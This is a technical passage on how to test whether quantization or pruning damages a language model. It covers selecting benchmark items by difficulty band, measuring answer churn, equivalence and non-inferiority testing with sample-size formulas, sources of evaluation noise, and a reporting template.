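Random selection is a good starting point. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) estimated scores on 44 text benchmarks from a tenth of the items. Random samples had an average error of 3.2 points, compared with 6.8 for Anchor Points, which picks representative items using earlier models' results. Because a random sample is occasionally far off, Ling and colleagues draw many, run a few cheap models on the full pool of items, and keep the sample on which those models' scores come closest to their scores on the pool. This lowered the average error to 2.7 points.

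Small test sets often can't distinguish similar models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found that with 10 items, no selection method could reliably rank two models that were 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Ranking fairly similar models often took about 250 items, and at that size choosing items at random worked about as well as the specialized selection methods. Losses from compression are often smaller than 3.5 points.

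A set that ranks models well may still miss damage, because its designers usually want it to reproduce the full benchmark's average, and even a perfect estimate of that average can hide a loss on hard items. Some methods also use the model's estimated ability to predict its results on questions it wasn't given. That assumes the edited model fails in the usual pattern, which is what the evaluator needs to check. She and Lin tested a method that reused old results for questions the agent had almost always passed or almost always failed. If an edit made the agent fail a question it used to pass, the reused result would hide the failure.

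*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) discards items on which nearly all models get the same result. This makes sense for ranking, but it removes items that every normal model gets right and a damaged one might get wrong. It is still uncertain whether reduced sets detect damage in practice, since She and Lin acknowledge that they measured errors in scores and rankings, not missed regressions. Item-response theory is useful for finding frontier items, but the evaluator should add easy and nearly unsolved ones and compare the two models' actual answers in each difficulty band.

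### What the items should require

Most items should require written answers, because pruned models can often pick a correct answer that they can no longer write. The evaluator should grade these answers twice, once strictly and once ignoring small formatting errors. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading but only 0.04 points below under looser grading. The strict loss matters for software that needs an exact format, but it may not matter to a person reading the answer.

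The suite also needs long tasks, including some with the same baseline pass rate as shorter ones, to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

Items that test rare knowledge should have rare answers, not just rare subjects. Items with a wrong answer that is more familiar than the right one are especially useful. When Wang and Bagci damaged models until the models named the wrong capital city, the wrong city was usually more common in training text than the right one.

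An evaluation suite should include subjects and languages that are missing from the calibration data, the sample text that many compression methods rely on. A test on text similar to the calibration data may make the compressed model look better than it is on other text. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned experts from gpt-oss-20b using either competition mathematics or general web text. The version calibrated on mathematics scored higher on MathQA (40.8 percent compared with 38.9) but lower on MMLU (58.5 percent compared with 61.7). Both versions scored above the unpruned model, so these figures compare calibration texts and don't measure damage from pruning. English calibration worked well for seven languages under moderate pruning, but under heavier pruning performance fell faster when the calibration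 and test languages differed.

An evaluation suite should report results by these groups as well as by difficulty. *CASPER* (2026) follows earlier researchers in arguing for measuring regression on groups of related items, because single items are too fine a measure and the overall score is too coarse. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, for example, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) report that one set of added instructions raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on 53 items of a mathematics test by 6.60 points and lowered it by 4.93 on the other 71, leaving the average almost unchanged. The 53 items shared an answer option that was correct whenever it appeared, and the instructions told the model to pick it.

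### Leaked and worn-out items

If a model saw an item and its answer during training, its pass rate may reflect memory more than ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such items in four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). Giving no credit for leaked items lowered ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's score from 100 to 3.66 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 91.21 to 17.21 percent on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points on average across the benchmarks. These drops are upper limits on the effect of leakage, since a model might have solved some leaked items anyway.

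If test items leaked into the training data, a test of an intervention could understate or overstate the damage. A compressed model may still reproduce a memorized answer that it can no longer work out, or lose a memorized answer while its reasoning is intact. Private items, items written after the model's training ended, and generated problems with new numbers all reduce the risk. For distillation, the evaluator has to consider the student's training text as well as the teacher's.

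Items also become less useful as models improve. MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and IFEval had too few useful items for the three OpenAI models that Xu and Wu tested. But a benchmark can be saturated for one model and still be useful for another. The 470 open models in Yauney and colleagues' data scored between 10 and 59 percent on MMLU-Pro, so that benchmark could still supply plenty of frontier items for a small model.

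Designers can renew a benchmark by removing the easiest items. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262 by dropping saturated items and those that models could answer with little use of the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their ranking hardly changed. For judging interventions, moving saturated items into the easy band is better than discarding them all.

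The items need to be sorted again for each new baseline. She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any major change to a model, its prompts or its tools, and running the full benchmark from time to time. The evaluator should use the baseline's sorting attempts to decide which items to replace, and never an edited model's performance, which would bring back the selection trap.

### A 1,000-item suite for one planned edit

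Suppose a developer plans to store each weight of an open-weight reasoning model in 4 bits. The rounding method is tuned on English web text and mathematics problems, but the model's users also write software and ask questions in other languages.

The developer gathers 3,000 items and runs the baseline four times on each. If it solves half of them every time, the developer keeps a random 200 of those 1,500 and sets the rest aside. The remaining 1,700 items get 16 more attempts each. This takes about 39,000 attempts instead of the 60,000 needed to run every item 20 times. The developer then chooses items at random within each band and subject:

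| Content | Easy | Frontier | Nearly unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science with long written solutions | 30 | 200 | 50 |
| Software tasks | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| Short written answers about rare facts | 30 | 150 | 0 |
| Questions in languages other than English | 30 | 150 | 20 |
| Generated problems with a set number of steps | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Total items | 150 | 750 | 100 |
| Fresh attempts per item, for each model | 8 | 20 | 100 |

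Half of the frontier items come from the upper band and half from the lower. The suite excludes nearly unsolved items about rare facts, because an occasional success on those may be a lucky guess. The developer fixes the list and the grading rules before running the compressed model. Each model then makes 26,200 fresh attempts, 15,000 of them on frontier items.

On the easy items, a baseline with a pass rate of 99 percent would fail about 12 of its 1,200 attempts. If compression made 2 percent of outputs repeat endlessly, failures would rise to about 36.

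Suppose the baseline scores 70 percent in the frontier's upper band and 30 percent in its lower band, and the compressed model scores 63.4 percent in the upper band, a loss of 0.3 in log-odds. A uniform loss would lower the score in the lower band to about 24 percent. If that score falls to 18 percent instead, the loss there is about 0.67, more than twice as large, which suggests that compression did more damage on harder items. The developer can then check whether the extra loss appears in every subject. If it appears only in software and other languages, the likely cause is the calibration text, and the developer can add examples of both to that text and quantize the model again.

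## How much evidence does it take to call a change free?

### Answers change in both directions

Dutta and colleagues compared models quantized by six methods with the originals on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6 percent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Quantized models with high rates of such churn were also clearly worse in open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4. Dutta and colleagues therefore want developers to report churn as well as accuracy.

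Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 public comparisons, each between an altered model and its baseline on a single task. Median churn was 12.0 percent, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. The most extreme comparison with identical scores used 198 geography questions, and 34 answers went from right to wrong while 34 went from wrong to right.

The ratio of five partly reflects how small many of these comparisons were. With 198 items and 12 percent churn, luck alone would produce a net change of 1.7 points or more about half the time. On a larger test, gains and losses can cancel almost completely. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list, on 31,275 questions. A 4-bit version got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, but its total score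 fell by only six questions. The 95 percent interval for the change in score ran from a loss of 0.20 points to a gain of 0.16, which is strong evidence that the average score barely changed.

Churn alone doesn't show that a model has got worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 25,282 items. Repeating the run, or changing the hardware or serving software, changed the result on 1.3 to 2.8 percent of them. One 8-bit version had 8.7 percent churn and no measurable loss of accuracy, while another, with an 8-bit cache, had 9.0 percent churn and lost 0.8 points.

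### Why "no significant loss" proves little

Suppose a compressed model attempts 30 contest problems once each. It fails 5 that the baseline solved and solves 2 that the baseline failed, so its score is 10 points lower. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, uses only the 7 problems whose outcomes changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least 5 of the 7 changes would be losses 23 percent of the time, so the drop isn't statistically significant. But the results are also compatible with a true loss of 24 points.

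As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a non-significant result means that evidence for a difference is absent, not that there is no difference. Researchers often confuse the two. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost always based on a non-significant result. Treating a non-significant result as proof of no loss also rewards weak testing, because the fewer items a developer runs, the less likely a real loss is to reach significance.

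A very large test has the opposite problem: it can detect losses that may be too small to matter. When Kübler and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama an 8-bit cache, its score on 20,282 items fell by 0.29 points, with a p-value of 0.025. They counted a loss if any of three tests gave a p-value below 0.05. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a strict correction for running three tests would require a p-value below 0.017. Even if the loss is real, it is unlikely to exceed about half a point, which many users would accept.

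### Testing against a margin

Equivalence testing checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore. Drug researchers developed it to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, m, and then tests two assumptions with one-sided tests: that the altered model is m points worse than the baseline, and that it is m points better. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5 percent level, the models can be called equivalent within m. This requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the net change to lie entirely between −m and +m.

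The number of items needed depends on churn. Each item contributes −1 to the net change if the altered model loses it, +1 if it gains it, and 0 otherwise. If there is no true difference, the variance of these values equals the churn, so the standard error of the net change is √(churn / n) for n items. Singh uses the formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / m².

The first constant sets the 5 percent error rate, and the second gives an unchanged model an 80 percent chance of passing one of the tests. In Singh's comparison of two 4-bit versions of one model, churn was 17.66 percent. Testing for a margin of 2 points would take 6.18 × 0.1766 / 0.02², or about 2,730 items, but the comparison used 1,000.

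Singh presents 2,730 items as the number needed for the full two-sided test, but that is too few. A model has to pass both of its one-sided tests, and with 2,730 items an unchanged model would do so only about 60 percent of the time. Lakens's formula allows for this by replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the requirement to 3,781 items.

A developer who is worried only about a loss can use just one of the two tests, the non-inferiority test, which checks whether the altered model is less than m points worse. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes that this test needs fewer participants than a two-sided test with the same power. It suits most interventions, because nobody would reject a compressed model for scoring higher than its baseline, although a large unexpected gain is a reason to check the grading. This test requires 2,730 items.

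With 30 contest problems and 20 percent churn, the smallest margin a non-inferiority test could be expected to certify is 2.487 × √(0.20 / 30), or about 20 points. For the two-sided test it is about 24. The formula is only approximate when about six items change, but 30 problems are clearly too few to support a claim about a few points.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items. The formula also assumes that the true difference is zero. If compression really lowers the score by 1 point and the margin is 2, the test has to distinguish a loss of 1 point from a loss of 2, which takes about 10,900 items at 17.66 percent churn.

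### The margin has to come first

The evaluator should base the margin on the smallest loss that would matter to users, and has to set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, almost any result can pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI graders, reports margins calculated from its own data but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be. If such a limit is larger than any margin people would have accepted in advance, the result is inconclusive.

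Singh audited 16 explicit or implied claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents. None had a declared margin or item-level results for the tasks it covered. Five came with too little information to assess. Of the other 11, 10 were based on enough items for a 2-point margin, even by the stricter two-sided count. The remaining claim, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, was borderline, with 1,838 items when the formula required 2,010. Singh had to estimate churn from other models because none of the sources reported it.

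The audit first used a 2-point margin and found 1 of 12 claims too weakly tested. Singh then used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, and published a count of 4. Singh later withdrew that count and returned to 2 points throughout, because the reported differences were results, not tolerances chosen beforehand.

Most of the claims that Singh could assess therefore had enough items to support a statement about the average. The same evidence would be much weaker for hard items, which may be only a small part of each test.

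### Churn and the number of items

Singh provides typical churn rates for planning a test. The table shows the number of items needed for a 2-point margin. The last column gives Singh's numbers corrected for the two-sided test.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items for non-inferiority | Items for two-sided equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
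| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

These numbers depend on running both models on the same items. If the evaluator treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of items, the requirement in the last row would rise from 1,855 to 7,722.

Models scored lower on GPQA than on MMLU, yet GPQA needs only about a third as many items. Singh concludes that churn, not difficulty, sets the sample size. The formula supports this, since it doesn't include difficulty. The comparison between the two benchmarks is less convincing, because all the GPQA results come from Red Hat's recent models, while all the MMLU results come from older community versions, which had nearly three times as much churn overall. A fairer comparison uses Red Hat's results alone. Their median churn was 4.8 percent on GPQA and 14.1 percent on MATH, so two hard tests can need very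 different numbers of items.

Difficulty still matters indirectly because it affects churn. If a model samples its answers, two attempts at an item with pass rate p give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 50 percent for an item the model solves half the time, but only 4 percent for one it solves 2 or 98 percent of the time. Frontier items will therefore show high churn even if the model hasn't changed.

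An evaluator should measure churn on the kind of item the claim is about. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a small model that chooses between named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3 percent of its answers on questions like those in its training data, but 21.4 percent on public benchmark questions, where its accuracy was near chance. An evaluator who used the 4.3 percent figure to plan a test on the benchmark questions would run about a fifth of the items needed.

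Removing items with stable results from a test raises churn. When Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro, 5,604 gave the same result every time. Without these items, churn under 4-bit quantization rose from 20.6 to 31.1 percent, and the smaller test still included 86 percent of the items that had changed. The smaller test takes less compute, but the margin has to change because a 2-point loss on the full test is about a 3.5-point loss on the remaining items.

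### Small bands and repeated attempts

A claim about hard items has to rest on the hard items alone, which leaves fewer of them to test. Repeated attempts help, but only up to a point. If both models make k attempts at each of n items, the standard error of the net change is

√[(τ² + w / k) / n].

Here w measures the random variation in single attempts. It is the average of p(1 − p) for the baseline plus the same average for the altered model, and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes in pass rate across items. More attempts reduce w / k but do not change τ².

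Suppose the baseline solves each item in a band 30 percent of the time. The intervention raises some pass rates and lowers others, with a standard deviation of 10 points and no change on average. The table shows the smallest margin an evaluator would have an 80 percent chance of certifying with a non-inferiority test.

| Attempts per item | 30 items | 375 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 points | 8.3 points |
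| 20 | 7.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 4.5 points | 1.3 points |

Twenty attempts at each of 30 problems provide less information than one attempt at each of 600 problems. Treating the two as equivalent would give a margin of error of 6.6 points, which is too small. Even unlimited attempts at the same 30 problems can't show how the model would do on other contest problems.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these two parts prediction noise and data noise, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing and runs each problem once. Pairing the results lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and adding repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. An evaluator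 with few hard items should therefore run each one many times before looking for more items.

Each band also needs its own margin. A 2-point loss removes 2.5 percent of the solves in a band where the baseline scores 80 percent, but two thirds of them in a band where it scores 3 percent. One solution is to set a single margin in log-odds and convert it to percentage points for each band. A margin of 0.3 allows a loss of 7.4 points at a pass rate of 50 percent but only 0.5 points at 2 percent.

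How to correct for testing several bands depends on the claim. To claim that no band lost more than its margin, the developer must pass the test in every band. Each test can keep its 5 percent error rate, because one failure blocks the claim. But an unchanged model with an 80 percent chance of passing in each of four bands has only about a 41 percent chance of passing in all four. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 1.7 times as many items in each band.

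A developer who checks many groups for damage needs to correct for the number of tests. With 20 independent groups and a 5 percent error rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The simplest remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value below 0.0025. The same correction applies if the developer wants to pick out the groups that passed and call the change free for those.

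Kübler and colleagues offer an alternative that finds the most significant drop in any group and uses simulation to estimate how often chance would produce one as large. It works best when the damage is confined to one group. Pooling all the items works better when damage is widespread, but it can dilute a loss on a small group of hard items, as an average score does.

### Noise from the test itself

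Two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured this noise on 2,400 questions, using Clef and a smaller model of the same kind. Restarting the server, changing the software or processing more requests at once changed at most 0.92 percent of answers. Quantization changed 0.9 to 2.1 percent at 8 bits and 3.5 to 5.8 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit effects were clearly larger than the noise, but some of the 8-bit effects were not. Evaluators can measure the noise by running the baseline twice, with a restart in between, and reporting the share of answers that changed.

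The text used to tune a quantization method adds another kind of noise. Singh drew five sets of samples from the same collection of web text and used each set to tune both GPTQ and AWQ, testing four models on two benchmarks. In 5 of the 8 model-benchmark combinations, the higher-scoring method depended on the draw. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen on GSM8K, the results ranged from GPTQ leading by 2.2 points to AWQ leading by 2.3. Averaging all five draws gave more stable rankings. A developer releasing one quantized model needs to test only that model, but anyone claiming that a quantization method is free should test several draws.

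Grading can outweigh all of these effects. Singh used two rules to extract answers from the same GSM8K output and got very different scores. Much of the gap arose because the strict rule expected a bare number and rejected answers such as "$18". On a subset of 200 problems, switching rules changed the result on 45.5 percent of items, while quantizing the model changed it on an average of 28.7 percent. Using the same rule for both models doesn't fully solve the problem. If compression makes a model write dollar signs more often, the strict rule will make this change of format look like a loss of mathematical ability.

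### A reporting template

Singh proposes that every claim of equivalence include a margin declared in advance, a paired test at that margin, churn as well as net change, the number of items used, the number required, and the item-level results. A claim about hard problems should give all of these for each difficulty band, along with the noise measurements. The table gives an invented example of such a report, for the lower frontier band of a model with 4-bit weights.

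| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Intervention and baseline | 4-bit weights compared with the 16-bit original; same software, hardware, prompts and token limit |
| Band | Items the baseline solved in 2 to 9 of 20 sorting attempts, which the scores below exclude |
| Claim and margin, set in advance | The pass rate falls by less than 3 points |
| Items and attempts | 375 items, 20 attempts per model; the plan required at least 210 items |
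| Scores | 30.0% before, 29.2% after |
| Net change and standard error | −0.8 points, standard error 0.9 |
| Lower 95% limit, one-sided | −2.3 points |
| Churn between single attempts | 43% between the models, 42% between two baseline runs |
| Calibration draws | One, because the claim covers only this released model |
| Grading | Strict and lenient rules, with scores under both |
| Item-level results | Every answer and grade, with the grading code |
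| Verdict | No loss of 3 points or more in this band |

The verdict holds because the lower limit, −2.3, is above −3. If the limit had been −3.4, the developer should have called the result inconclusive, even though the measured loss might be under 1 point. The developer could then test more items, or publish the interval without calling the change free. Widening the margin to 4 points after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of declaring it in advance.
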